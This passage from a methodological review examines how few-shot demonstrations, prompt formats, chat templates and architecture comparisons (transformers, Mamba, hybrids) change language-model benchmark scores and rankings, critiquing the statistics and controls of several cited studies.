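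The reversal between the 70B and 8B models is much too large to be due to chance. The 70B model leads by 0.38 with no examples in the prompt and trails by 0.23 with two. If the two models' errors are independent, the published confidence intervals imply a 95% margin of about 0.08 for each gap, so the gaps are about 10 and 6 standard errors. Both are clearly significant even after correcting for a search through ten pairs of models and six example counts.

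Other differences in the table are less certain. The 70B model's zero-shot lead over Gemini is 0.02, less than one standard error, so the experiment doesn't show which model is best without demonstrations. Gemini's gain with two demonstrations (p = 0.23) and GPT-4o-mini's with eight (p = 0.12) could also be due to chance. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that detecting gains of that size would take at least 700 articles.

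The experiment also covers only one task. It uses one set of demonstrations for each count, so the effect of the number of demonstrations can't be separated from the effect of the particular ones chosen. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.695, 0.820 and 0.704 with one, two and three demonstrations, which looks more like sensitivity to particular examples than a trend. Repeating each count with many different sets would show whether the number of demonstrations or the choice of examples explains these differences.

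One, two or three demonstrations also can't cover all four topics. If a model favors the labels it has just seen, it should do badly with a few demonstrations and recover once every topic appears. Llama 3.3 70B roughly fits this pattern, scoring lowest with two demonstrations and partly recovering with five. Scout doesn't fit it, since it scores the same with eight as with one. Scores by topic at each count would help test this explanation, but the paper averages its topic scores over all counts.

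Dwivedi and Soni suggest that the 70B model already has a good representation of the task, that a few examples disrupt it by leading the model to reason about them, and that more examples bring the model back to giving short answers. For Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, they suggest that different examples send tokens through different experts. They tested neither explanation and left measurements of attention and expert routing to future work. The 70B model is dense and its performance fell further than Scout's, so a large fall can occur without expert routing.

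### A reversal without a collapse

A model can also lose its place because its rivals improve. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested twelve models with downloadable weights on 204 Ukrainian news items in seven categories, with and without demonstrations. Two models produced unusable output, which leaves ten to rank. Five of them show the range:

| News topics | Zero-shot, % | Rank | Few-shot, % | Rank |
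|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.3 | 1 | 55.9 | 9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.8 | 2 | 72.5 | 4 |
| Nemotron 8B | 51.0 | 4 | 77.0 | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8 | 6 | 73.0 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.9 | 10 | 54.4 | 10 |

When demonstrations are added to the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B drops from first place to ninth. It loses only 2.5 points, or five articles, which is well within chance, while the other nine models gain 27 points on average. Its first place was also uncertain, since it led Qwen3 32B by a single article. Its reversal with Qwen3 8B is unlikely to be due to chance. Llama leads by 22.5 points without demonstrations and trails by 17.1 with them, and the 95% margins are a little over 9 points.

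The second task was to predict the outcome of Ukrainian court cases, again with seven possible answers. Demonstrations raised scores by only 3.4 points on average, compared with 24 on the news items. Llama 3.3 70B lost one point and stayed in fourth place, level with Mistral 7B. The legal demonstrations may have helped less because Ovcharov cut them from what were typically thousands of characters to 300 to fit the smaller models.

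In both experiments, Llama 3.3 70B led on news topics without demonstrations and lost its lead with them. But its own score fell by 0.27 in one experiment and by 2.5 percentage points in the other. The experiments differed in language, number of topics, demonstrations and the numerical precision of the model. Adding demonstrations therefore does not always lower this model's score by a large amount, even on the same kind of task.

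Ovcharov then looked inside the models for a reason. As a model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A natural idea is that demonstrations hurt by pushing the hidden state away from the one that leads to the right answer. If so, the models whose hidden states move furthest should lose the most. Ovcharov measured the movement at the position where the model gives its answer:

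shift = 1 − cos(hidden state without demonstrations, hidden state with demonstrations)

The shift is zero if the two lists point in the same direction, and grows as they diverge. It barely predicted which models gained from demonstrations (r = 0.20), possibly because the few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long, and added length can move the hidden state regardless of content.

To measure the effect of length, Ovcharov replaced the demonstrations with random text of the same length. Subtracting the hidden-state shift caused by random text from the shift caused by demonstrations gives the *content delta*, an estimate of the effect of content alone. In Llama 3.3 70B, demonstrations caused a shift of 0.319 and random text caused a shift of 0.252, so the content delta is 0.067 and random text accounts for 79% of the shift. In the other models, random text accounts for 11% to 61%.

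Models with a larger content delta tended to gain more on the news task (Spearman's rho = 0.65 across the ten models, p = 0.043), which is the opposite of what the distortion idea predicts. But the correlation is sensitive to which models are included. Ovcharov reports that rho falls to 0.50 without Granite 8B, the model with the largest content delta, but the values in the paper's table give 0.86 without Granite and 0.51 without Llama 3.3 70B. Random text also differs from demonstrations in grammar and word frequencies, not only in meaning.

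In a final test, Ovcharov blocked the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer, from attending to any demonstration. Llama's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, slightly above its zero-shot score of 58.3%. Ovcharov takes this as causal evidence that the content of the demonstrations was harming accuracy. But the rise amounts to seven articles, and chance could produce it unless nearly all the changed answers went from wrong to right. The block was also incomplete, because the tokens of the test article could still attend to the demonstrations and pass information from them to the last token. Ovcharov ran Llama with its weights compressed to 4 bits each and did not repeat the test at full precision, so the harm may come partly from the compression.

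### Over-prompting

Current models can read far more text than eight examples take up, and testers sometimes use many more. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) gave seven models up to 160 examples for sorting software requirements, which are statements of what a program must do. They use *over-prompting* to mean adding examples past the point where performance begins to fall.

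The first task was to tell functional requirements (what the software does) from non-functional ones (how well it does it). On the larger of two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B performed best with roughly 5 to 20 examples, then declined slowly. DeepSeek-V3 leveled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start. On the smaller dataset, with more than 20 examples, Llama 3.2 3B either answered at random or always answered "functional".

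For these curves, Tang and colleagues chose the examples for each test sentence by how many distinctive words they shared with it, taking the closest first. Going from 20 examples to 160 therefore added less and less relevant ones. The decline could come from the larger number of examples or from their lower relevance. Tang and colleagues suggest that Mistral 7B kept improving because of the form of attention used in its training, but they don't test this.

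The models peak at different numbers of examples, so any single number favors some of them. On the smaller dataset, with each model at its best number of examples, Llama 3.1 8B tied with DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 80 times as large, at an F1 of 95%, and GPT-4o scored 93%. With finer categories, the scores of the two Llama models and Gemma 3 4B fell sharply as examples were added, while DeepSeek-V3's score was still rising between 120 and 160 examples. A comparison at 160 examples would therefore make DeepSeek-V3 look far better than Llama 3.1 8B, although their best scores on this task were almost equal, at 90.6% and 90.0%.

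### Demonstrations with images

The most severe losses occur in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) tested eleven open models of this kind, using images with their correct labels as demonstrations. On photographs in four categories, eight of the eleven lost accuracy as the number of demonstrations grew.

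Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 94% with no demonstrations to 38% with 64. Most of the drop came with the first demonstration, which lowered its score to 43%. The score rose to 61% with two demonstrations, then settled in the low forties. All its answers remained valid labels, so parse failures can't explain the drop. In some other models, parse failures do explain part of the drop. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B fell from 72% to 4% with eight demonstrations, but at least 90% of its answers at that point could not be parsed.

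These falls changed which model scored higher. Qwen2-VL-2B started ahead of SmolVLM-2B, 94% to 80%, but ended behind it, 44% to 73%, at the largest number of demonstrations in the main comparison (16 for Qwen and 8 for SmolVLM). Their order also reversed on pictures of clothing. However, each setting had only 25 test images, so either of Qwen's initial leads could be due to chance.

Rostami also tested four commercial models. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 88% to 12% with four demonstrations and then partly recovered, while the other three models had no such drop. The result comes from a single run on 24 to 40 images, and 12% is below the 25% expected from guessing. The commercial models tended to answer at length, so if Sonnet's answers became wordier, the scoring program may have missed some correct ones.

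A second version of the test replaced the category names with arbitrary words, so a model could answer correctly only by learning from the demonstrations which word went with which category. Sonnet 4.5 and the other commercial models did this, reaching 50% to 89% accuracy with eight demonstrations. Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM-2B stayed near 25%, although SmolVLM-2B had barely lost accuracy with the ordinary names. A model can therefore keep most of its accuracy when demonstrations are added without learning from them. Sonnet's results suggest that a model can also learn from demonstrations in one version of a task while losing accuracy in the other.

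Rostami attributes the collapse to copying. With one demonstration, Qwen2-VL-2B repeated the demonstration's label for 83% of the test images, although only a quarter of them belonged to that category. With more demonstrations, it gave the most recent demonstration's label 35% to 42% of the time. A perfect model would give that label 25% of the time on balanced categories, so copying explains the first fall much better than the later scores.

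Rostami trained small sets of extra weights in different parts of the model to locate the fault. The test used 16 demonstrations and drawings of shapes with arbitrary labels. Extra weights in the first third of the language model's layers raised accuracy from 39% to 96%, while a comparable number in the last third lowered it to 8%. A much smaller set in the part that connects the image encoder to the language model raised accuracy to 91%. So the fault seems to lie in how the model combines images with their labels, before it produces an answer.

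The paper argues that later training, rather than size, decides which models collapse, but its best-controlled comparison suggests that size matters. It describes Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen2-VL-7B as sharing a training recipe and differing only in scale, yet the larger one fell only from 96% to 79% on the photographs and learned the arbitrary labels well. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model fell from 84% to 24%.

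### Worked reasoning as demonstrations

To test models on mathematics, people have often used examples that contain a full chain of thought, which used to be the standard way to get a model to reason. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such examples still help. They told every model to reason step by step, with or without examples, on two sets of problems, the grade-school GSM8K and the harder MATH.

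In the initial GSM8K results, scores were higher with examples in the prompt. However, the evaluation program took the last number in the output as the answer, although models were instructed to put the answer in a box. A model given no examples might box the right answer, then write another number and be marked wrong. When Cheng and colleagues scored the boxed number instead, the zero-shot scores rose above all the few-shot ones. The comparison was still uneven because they corrected the scoring only for the zero-shot outputs. In later comparisons that used the corrected scoring for every setting, recent strong models generally did as well or better without examples.

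Cheng and colleagues also tested which parts of the examples mattered under the original scoring. Replacing the example questions with "xxx" reduced the benefit somewhat. Replacing the reasoning too, but keeping the phrase "So the answer is", reduced it further. Replacing everything brought scores back to about the zero-shot level. Much of the benefit had come from showing models how to end an answer in a form the program could read.

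With the corrected scoring, examples still improved the accuracy of three weaker models, Llama 3.2 1B and the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. These models apparently gained from seeing intermediate steps that they could not reliably produce themselves. Adding examples therefore narrows the gap between weak and strong models, even when the scoring is fair to both.

The paper concludes that strong models largely ignore the examples, partly because replacing half of the words in them with "XXX" hardly changed the scores of the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B. It also cites the little attention that Qwen2.5-7B paid to the examples, but Ovcharov found that the share of attention a model gives to examples had no relation to how much it gained (r = 0.02).

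One result in the paper's appendix suggests that the examples affected Llama 3.1 8B's answers even though its accuracy barely changed. The model missed 183 of 1,319 GSM8K problems without examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 of these were the same problems. The examples therefore changed the outcome on 183 problems, 92 from wrong to right and 91 from right to wrong.

Even excellent examples can lower a reasoning model's accuracy. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five smaller reasoning models worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to problems that closely resembled each test question. Two of the five had been trained on R1's solutions. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points compared with no examples, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, three examples lowered it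 by 4 to 8 points. AIME has only 30 problems, so the size of each loss on it is uncertain, but all five models did worse with examples on both tests.

Wang and colleagues found that models copied steps from examples even when those steps did not apply to the new problem. In one case, the example and the test question both used the digits 1 to 8. The example split the digits into two groups with sums near 18, and the model did the same in a divisibility problem that needed a different approach. Removing the example after the reasoning stage, before the model wrote its final answer, eliminated part of the loss in performance. In a longer procedure, the model compared the two problems, extracted a general strategy and then solved the new problem without seeing the example's solution. This raised GPT-4.1's AIME score from 34% to 48%. The examples contained useful information, but just placing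 them in the prompt was a poor way to convey it.

A prompt can include examples whether or not it asks the model to reason in writing. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared direct answers with chain-of-thought answers, both with and without examples. Reasoning helped by a similar amount in both cases, and on nearly the same datasets.

### What a demonstration can supply

A demonstration can show a model the answer format, the permitted labels, the mapping from questions to answers and, if it includes worked reasoning, a pattern of steps to follow. Much of the benefit comes from the format and labels. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) separated these effects in four models. Demonstrations mainly helped the models give a permitted label in the expected form, and did little to help them tell the classes apart. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*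 (2022) tested examples of everyday reasoning placed before arithmetic questions. The examples helped substantially when they and the questions were both multiple-choice, and much less when the answer formats differed.

The same explanation fits Llama 3.1 8B on AG News. Adding one labeled article to the prompt raised its F1 from 0.525 to 0.865, and an article about one topic can hardly have taught it to recognize all four topics. It probably knew the topics already but did not reliably answer with a single label. Mistral 7B's zero-shot score of 6.9% in Ovcharov's news test also suggests a format problem, since random guessing among seven topics would give about 14%.

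The mapping matters more when the labels don't mean what a model expects. Tang and colleagues relabeled one of their datasets to follow a newer version of the software standard it was based on. All seven models then reached their best scores with fewer examples. The researchers attribute this to the new categories being closer to what the models had learned in training, which left less to learn from the examples. But the relabeling also reduced the categories from 12 to 9, which may have made the task easier.

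Larger models seem better able to use the mapping from inputs to labels in the demonstrations. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) tested small models with scrambled labels. This hardly affected a model with 0.13 billion parameters, but clearly hurt models with 0.5 and 1 billion. The smallest model can't have been relying much on which label went with which input. Wrong labels can therefore hurt a better model more.

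A model that already knows the format, the labels and the task gains little from examples. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Adding examples raised accuracy by 28.7 points for Llama 2 7B and 25.1 for Claude 3 Haiku. The strongest models hardly changed, except for Claude 3 Opus, which lost 6.8 points. In Ovcharov's news test, the models with the lowest zero-shot scores also tended to gain the most (rho = −0.74 between zero-shot score and gain). Some of that correlation arises from the calculation itself, because the gain is the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score.

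Having little to gain explains a flat score but not a loss. For a loss, the demonstrations must also mislead, and they can do so even when every label is correct. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define the usefulness of demonstration i in a set D as the change in the error rate when it is removed:

usefulness of i = error rate(D without i) − error rate(D)

A negative value means that the model does better without the demonstration. Whether a demonstration's label is correct depends only on the demonstration, but how useful the demonstration is also depends on the model, the other demonstrations and the test questions.

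Qiu and colleagues gave models 32 examples of sentences labelled positive or negative. They changed some sentences from "I can say … this film is wonderful" to "I can't say … this film is wonderful", and changed the labels to match. As the share of altered examples grew, accuracy on ordinary sentences fell, in some cases below the zero-shot level. The drop was generally largest for smaller models. Qiu and colleagues think that models infer from the examples what sort of sentence to expect, and then wrongly reverse the apparent sentiment of ordinary sentences. Correct examples can also mislead models by giving them labels to copy, as in Rostami's experiment, or solution steps to copy, as in Wang's.

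The effect of examples on a ranking therefore depends on what each model cannot do without them and how easily they mislead it. If one model needs examples to follow the format and another doesn't, a few examples can close the gap between them or reverse their order. The order may stay the same if both models need the same help. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* compared models trained on different curricula and found that cutting the number of examples to one changed the scores but not the ranking of the curricula.

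## Experiments that compare architectures

Released models with different architectures usually also differ in training data, size and fine-tuning, and any of these could cause a collapse or a reversal. To isolate the effect of architecture, an experimenter has to train the models as well as test them. In 2024, Waleffe and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, trained a transformer and two state-space models, Mamba and its successor Mamba-2, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens with the same training settings. Each model had a little over 8 billion parameters.

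### One benchmark in three formats

On five common tests of science and everyday reasoning, the three models' averages were within 0.7 points of one another. On MMLU, the result depended on the format:

| MMLU score, % | Standard, 0-shot | Standard, 5-shot | Options listed, full answers scored, 0-shot | Same, 5-shot | Cloze, 0-shot | Cloze, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 38.3 | 46.3 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 37.3 | 39.2 |
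| Mamba | 28.6 | 28.0 | 27.4 | 29.2 | 38.3 | 39.3 |
| Mamba-2 | 28.9 | 29.2 | 28.5 | 30.7 | 37.7 | 38.2 |

With five demonstrations in the standard format, the transformer leads Mamba by 18 points, and Mamba scores 3 points above guessing. In the cloze format, the two are level. Mamba's largest lead, in the zero-shot cloze format, is one point, or 1.7 standard errors if we ignore pairing. Mamba therefore avoids the near-guessing score in the cloze format, but it doesn't clearly outperform the transformer.

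To answer with a letter, a model has to identify the best of the four options, match it to its letter, and carry that letter to the end of the prompt. Waleffe and colleagues suggest that the state-space models have the knowledge but need more training before they can route it to a single answer token. Attention layers are good at such routing, especially after a few demonstrations. The scores fit this explanation, since five demonstrations add 8 points to the transformer's score in the standard format and nothing to Mamba's.

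In the middle columns, the harness compares full answers instead of single letters, yet the state-space models still score between 27% and 31%. They do poorly whenever the prompt lists the options, so the problem isn't only with producing a letter. The transformer gets 46% with letters but 39% in cloze format, so the cloze test doesn't capture all of its knowledge. Two models with different knowledge could therefore get the same cloze score.

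The researchers also trained a transformer, a Mamba-2 model and a hybrid on 3.5 trillion tokens. The hybrid had 24 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers, with simpler layers in between.

| MMLU score after 3.5 trillion tokens, % | Standard, 0-shot | Standard, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Mamba-2 | 47.3 | 48.7 |
| Hybrid | 51.5 | 53.6 |

Mamba-2 leads the transformer by 1.6 points without demonstrations and trails by 1.4 with five. With about 14,000 questions, the 95% margin of error for each gap is 1.2 points, and comparing the models' answers question by question would narrow it. The reversal is therefore probably real for these two trained models. It is much weaker evidence about their architectures, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind at this scale. Training again from a different random start would change the scores, and without repeated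 runs we can't tell whether by less than a point or by several.

The 5-shot gap shrank from 17 points to 1.4, a change far too large to dismiss in this way. Mamba-2's collapse evidently depended on the stage of training and was not a permanent feature of the architecture. The longer run also used a different dataset, larger batches and a higher learning rate, so the number of tokens may not fully explain the change. The hybrid's rank also depended on the stage of training. It trailed the transformer on 5-shot MMLU early on, caught up at about 1.5 trillion tokens and finished 3.5 points ahead.

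### Copying from a phone book

The state-space models had a more persistent problem with copying. In the Phonebook task, the prompt contains a list of random names and phone numbers, two example questions with their answers, and a question about one person's number. The transformer trained on 1.1 trillion tokens was almost perfect on lists of up to 4,096 tokens, the maximum text length in its training. Mamba and Mamba-2 began to fail at about 500 tokens. Their wrong answers tended to have several correct digits in the correct places, so the models had kept an inexact record of the list.

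Waleffe and colleagues then changed the prompt to name the person before the list, so that a model needed to store only one number. Both state-space models improved, but they still failed on lists well within the length of their training texts. Even after longer training, on 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 couldn't answer accurately on lists of more than about 1,000 tokens, while the hybrid was perfect up to 5,500.

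This collapse is better evidence about architecture than the one on MMLU, because it persisted after a change of prompt and with three times as much training data. It still may not be a hard limit. Although a fixed-size summary can't hold an arbitrarily long phone book, it can hold one phone number, so the failure on the reworded prompt suggests that the models had not learned what to store. The researchers expected fine-tuning on the task to help but didn't try it.

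A smaller experiment found a similar weakness without using any text. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers and Mamba models of about the same size from scratch, on one task at a time, with lists of numbers as demonstrations. The two architectures did equally well at linear regression. The transformer also learned to recall which of 32 vectors went with a given key, but Mamba struggled. The result was reversed on a task called sparse parity, where each input was a list of ten numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer was the product of two of them. The model had to work out the positions of those two numbers from the examples. Mamba learned to do this, but the transformer did no better than guessing. Unfamiliar instructions can't explain either failure, because the models were tested on the same kind of input they had trained on. Park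 and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to large language models.

### Removing and restoring the mechanism

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, tested the routing idea inside the network by examining heads, the units within a layer that move information between tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer, they found that two kinds of head work together on multiple-choice questions. A *gather head* condenses each option into the last token of its line. An *aggregate head* in a later layer then combines these condensed options, giving the most weight to the correct one, and passes the result to the end of the prompt.

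The researchers cut the model down to its first 18 layers and kept only one head in each of the last two. The reduced model scored 66% on MMLU in the standard format, against 68% for the full model, but only 39% on six tests that compare the probabilities of answer texts, against 69% for the full model. Switching off either of the two heads lowered MMLU to about 25%, the level of guessing, and left the other scores unchanged. A transformer can thus lose nearly all its ability to choose the right letter without losing any more of its knowledge, as the routing idea predicts.

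They also tried to restore the ability in a state-space model. They built a copy of Llama from Mamba-2 layers, training each one separately to imitate the corresponding Llama layer. The copy scored close to Llama on the tests of answer texts (64% against 69%) but far below it on MMLU (33% against 67%). Replacing a single layer of the copy with Llama's original raised its MMLU score to 50%. Restoring only two heads in that layer had the same effect, while replacing most other layers did little or lowered the score.

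These results locate much of the copy's deficit in two heads. Other results in the paper suggest that state-space layers can largely learn the task, and the deficit doesn't show that they can't. Falcon-Mamba, a pure state-space model, also gathers and aggregates, though less sharply and with more heads. A fully trained state-space model derived from the same Llama scored 61% on MMLU.

Bick and colleagues also argue that a test's format can widen or narrow the gap between architectures. Switching off 30 attention heads in Llama 3.2 3B lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, from 45.5% to 41.9%. On a chat version of the same questions, in which the model writes its answer, the score fell from 76.8% to 43.2%. The scoring rule changed along with the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the larger drop. It also included only transformers, so it didn't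 test whether the format changes the gap between architectures.

### Newer models and hybrids

Few recent comparisons of architectures give the same questions in several formats. *Mamba-3* (2026) introduced a new state-space model and compared it with other models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. At 1.5 billion parameters, the basic version of Mamba-3 averaged 56.4% on seven common language tests, compared with 55.4% for a transformer. The tests did not include MMLU, on which earlier state-space models had scored very poorly.

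The paper tested separately whether models could find information in a passage. These tests used a cloze format, in which the model continues a text, to match how models are trained. The transformer still beat Mamba-3 on five of the six tests. On two tests of extracting facts from documents, it scored 48.9% to Mamba-3's 28.5% and 58.4% to Mamba-3's 23.4%. Cloze format had closed the gap on MMLU because it removes the list of options, so the model has nothing to look up. In these tests the answer is still in the passage, and the gap remains. The gap therefore seems to depend more on whether the model must retrieve something from the prompt than on whether the format is called cloze or multiple-choice.

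Transformer scores can collapse too. In another test, the model had to find a fact hidden in irrelevant text. On one version, the transformer scored 100% and Mamba-3 scored 95.4% at 2,048 tokens, the length of the training texts. At 4,096 tokens, the transformer scored zero and Mamba-3 scored 50.6%. *Mamba-3* suggests that the transformer's method of encoding word positions may be responsible. Two hybrids whose attention layers had no position encoding differed only in an added normalization step, yet they scored 9.4% and 96% at the longer length. Because small components can have such large effects, the transformer's zero is weak evidence about attention in general.

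Hybrids generally avoid the collapses of pure state-space models, but their rank can also depend on the prompt. Waleffe and colleagues found that their hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 standard short tests but seemed more sensitive to wording on long ones. On Musique, which requires combining facts from several documents, the hybrid scored between 10.6 and 16.2 and the transformer between 15.3 and 17.7, depending on minor changes to the prompt. They noted that most of the prompts for such tests had been optimized for transformers.

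They also saw an apparent reversal on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two articles, after extending both models to handle 16,000 tokens. The transformer led 48.6 to 42.2 when random Wikipedia passages filled the rest of the prompt, but the hybrid led 44.0 to 37.3 when the extra passages came from HotpotQA itself. The filler may not be the only cause, because the two versions came from different benchmarks with different scoring rules, and the hybrid's lead is about the size of its 95% margin of error.

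The gap was much larger on a test of tracking variables through a long text, where the hybrid scored 83% and the transformer 7%. The prompt contained one demonstration, and the transformer tended to copy the demonstration's answer, much as some of the vision-language models in Rostami's experiment copied labels. The paper doesn't report a run without the demonstration, which would show whether the transformer couldn't track variables or was misled by the example.

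In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent comparison with closely matched training. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3 7B, an open transformer, with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary as Mamba does. They trained the new model on up to 6 trillion tokens with nearly the same recipe.

| Score, % | Transformer, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Transformer, after mid-training | Hybrid, after mid-training |
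|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| Written answers to general questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |

After pretraining, the hybrid led on multiple choice and trailed on written answers and code. These groups contain different questions, so the split may not be an effect of format. After mid-training, a second stage on selected data, the hybrid led in all five groups on the same tests. This change may not be due to architecture alone, because the hybrid's mid-training followed a larger Olmo model's recipe, which merges the results of two runs. On four tests that the Olmo team had not used during development, the mid-trained hybrid led clearly on two and trailed by 0.1 points on the others.

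### When the training changes instead of the prompt

An older experiment shows how easily an effect of training can be mistaken for an effect of architecture. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) trained decoder-only and encoder-decoder models on 168 billion tokens each. Decoder-only models, which include nearly all current chatbots, have no separate encoder. Right after pretraining, the decoder-only model averaged 44.2% on about 30 zero-shot tests and the encoder-decoder model averaged 39.9%. Guessing would score 32.9%. But after the researchers fine-tuned their models on many tasks written as prompts, an encoder-decoder model did best.

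The change here was in the training rather than the prompt, so this isn't a ranking reversal as defined earlier. It also isn't a simple reversal between two architectures, because the winning encoder-decoder was of a kind that Wang and colleagues had left out of the first comparison. It had learned in pretraining to fill in missing pieces of text, and such models can't answer prompts without further training. The encoder-decoder that scored 39.9% had learned to continue text, and it was still among the weakest models after fine-tuning. The best architecture therefore depended on both pretraining and fine-tuning. The encoder-decoders were also larger, with 11 billion parameters compared with 4.8 billion for the others, because the researchers gave all models about the same amount of computation.

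Wang and colleagues checked whether prompts could explain part of the result. One of their two test collections used prompts that OpenAI had tuned by hand for GPT-3, a decoder-only model. Volunteers had written the prompts in the other collection without regard to any model's score, and encoder-decoders did relatively better on that collection. Encoder-decoders still did relatively better on the tasks in the volunteers' collection when the GPT-3 prompts were used for both collections. Most of the difference between the collections therefore came from the choice of tasks.

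### A claim that robustness comes from architecture

Some papers, such as *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026), draw conclusions about architecture from released models without matching their training. The researchers gave seven models 19 science and mathematics problems, each in its original form and seven rewritten ones. The rewrites included paraphrases, longer and shorter versions, and versions that added a contrasting scenario. The paper sorts the models into four "architectural families" and reports that each family has its own weaknesses and that larger models are less robust than smaller ones of the same family.

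The four model families, Hermes, Qwen3, DeepSeek and gpt-oss, come from different developers, so they differ in training data and fine-tuning as well as design. The paper lists both gpt-oss models as dense, although OpenAI built them as mixture-of-experts models. It suggests that the harm from contrasting scenarios reveals a fundamental limit of attention-based reasoning, but all seven models use attention, so there is no model without attention to compare them with.

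The measurements also have problems. A small language model scored each output by its similarity to a reference solution, without checking whether the final answer was right, so a correct answer in different words could lose points. The researchers ran each version of each problem only once and sampled tokens randomly, so some of the variation would have occurred even with identical prompts. They also cut off outputs at 1,024 tokens, which may have kept models that reason at length from reaching an answer.

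The claim about size doesn't match the paper's own results:

| Model | Average change in score (lower is steadier) | Outputs with a change below 0.05, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0.049 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.072 | 69.7 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 0.086 | 50.7 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 0.109 | 67.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.211 | 27.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.143 | 64.5 |

The smaller model is steadier on both measures only for Qwen3. For gpt-oss, the larger model is steadier on both, and for Hermes, the answer depends on the measure. The results may help someone choose among these seven models for similar problems, but they are not evidence of which designs are robust.

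### What a claim about architecture needs

To attribute a model's robustness or collapse to its architecture, researchers need to compare models with matched training data and size. Most comparisons of released models don't meet this requirement, including those between dense and mixture-of-experts models in Parupudi's 26 configurations. For the same reason, Dwivedi and Soni's results can't support their expert-routing explanation for Llama 4 Scout. Encoder-decoders need more parameters for the same computation, so "matched size" can mean equal parameters or equal computation, and careful researchers report both. If the gaps are only a few points, they should also train each design more than once. This is still uncommon even at small scales. For example, Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, compared several state-space designs at about 500 million parameters with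 one training run each.

The tests should use several formats, including some that require the model to find something in the prompt and some that don't, with wording that hasn't been tuned for one of the architectures. Letting each model use its own best format is a reasonable way to look for hidden knowledge, but it doesn't measure the same thing as a comparison in a common format. A claim about architecture is convincing only if the order of the models stays the same across formats and as training continues. The claim that state-space models know less than transformers does not meet this standard on MMLU. There is much stronger support for the claim that they are worse at retrieving exact details from a long prompt, which holds in both versions of Phonebook, in Park's tests with numbers and in the document tests of *Mamba-3*.

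Finally, the proposed mechanism should be tested separately. Bick and colleagues removed a component from one model, and performance collapsed. When they restored the corresponding component in another model, they recovered about half of the lost score. But improving a mechanism doesn't always improve the whole model. Rochau found that two new state-space designs beat Mamba-3 on the hardest recall task in small models, but were slightly worse at predicting ordinary text in larger models.

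## Experiments on the system prompt

Two testers can give a model the same instructions and questions and still use different prompts. System-prompt text can come from the tester or application developer, from the model's chat template, or from the company hosting the model. The tester writes only the first and may not know about the other two.

### Where the text comes from

A *chat template* is a small program, distributed with a model, that joins the system prompt and the user's messages into one text and marks where each part begins. Some templates also add text. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) kept the default system message in the templates of the Qwen2.5 models, but left the system prompt empty for models without a default. The templates of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS insert the current date. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning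 in Large Language Models* (2025) deleted the date from Llama's template to make the comparison with other models fair. If a model's template had no place for a system prompt, the researchers added it to the user's message.

Some testers skip the template. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models with and without it, on 200 mathematics questions per model, and all six scored lower with the template. An earlier team, whose results the paper tried to reproduce, had used the template for three Qwen models but not for Llama 3.2 3B. That team's results therefore compare Llama and the Qwen models under different setups.

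Text added on a server is harder to detect. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 for the current date through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The model returned the correct date even though its template contains no date, the system prompt was empty and it had no internet access, so the provider must have supplied the date.

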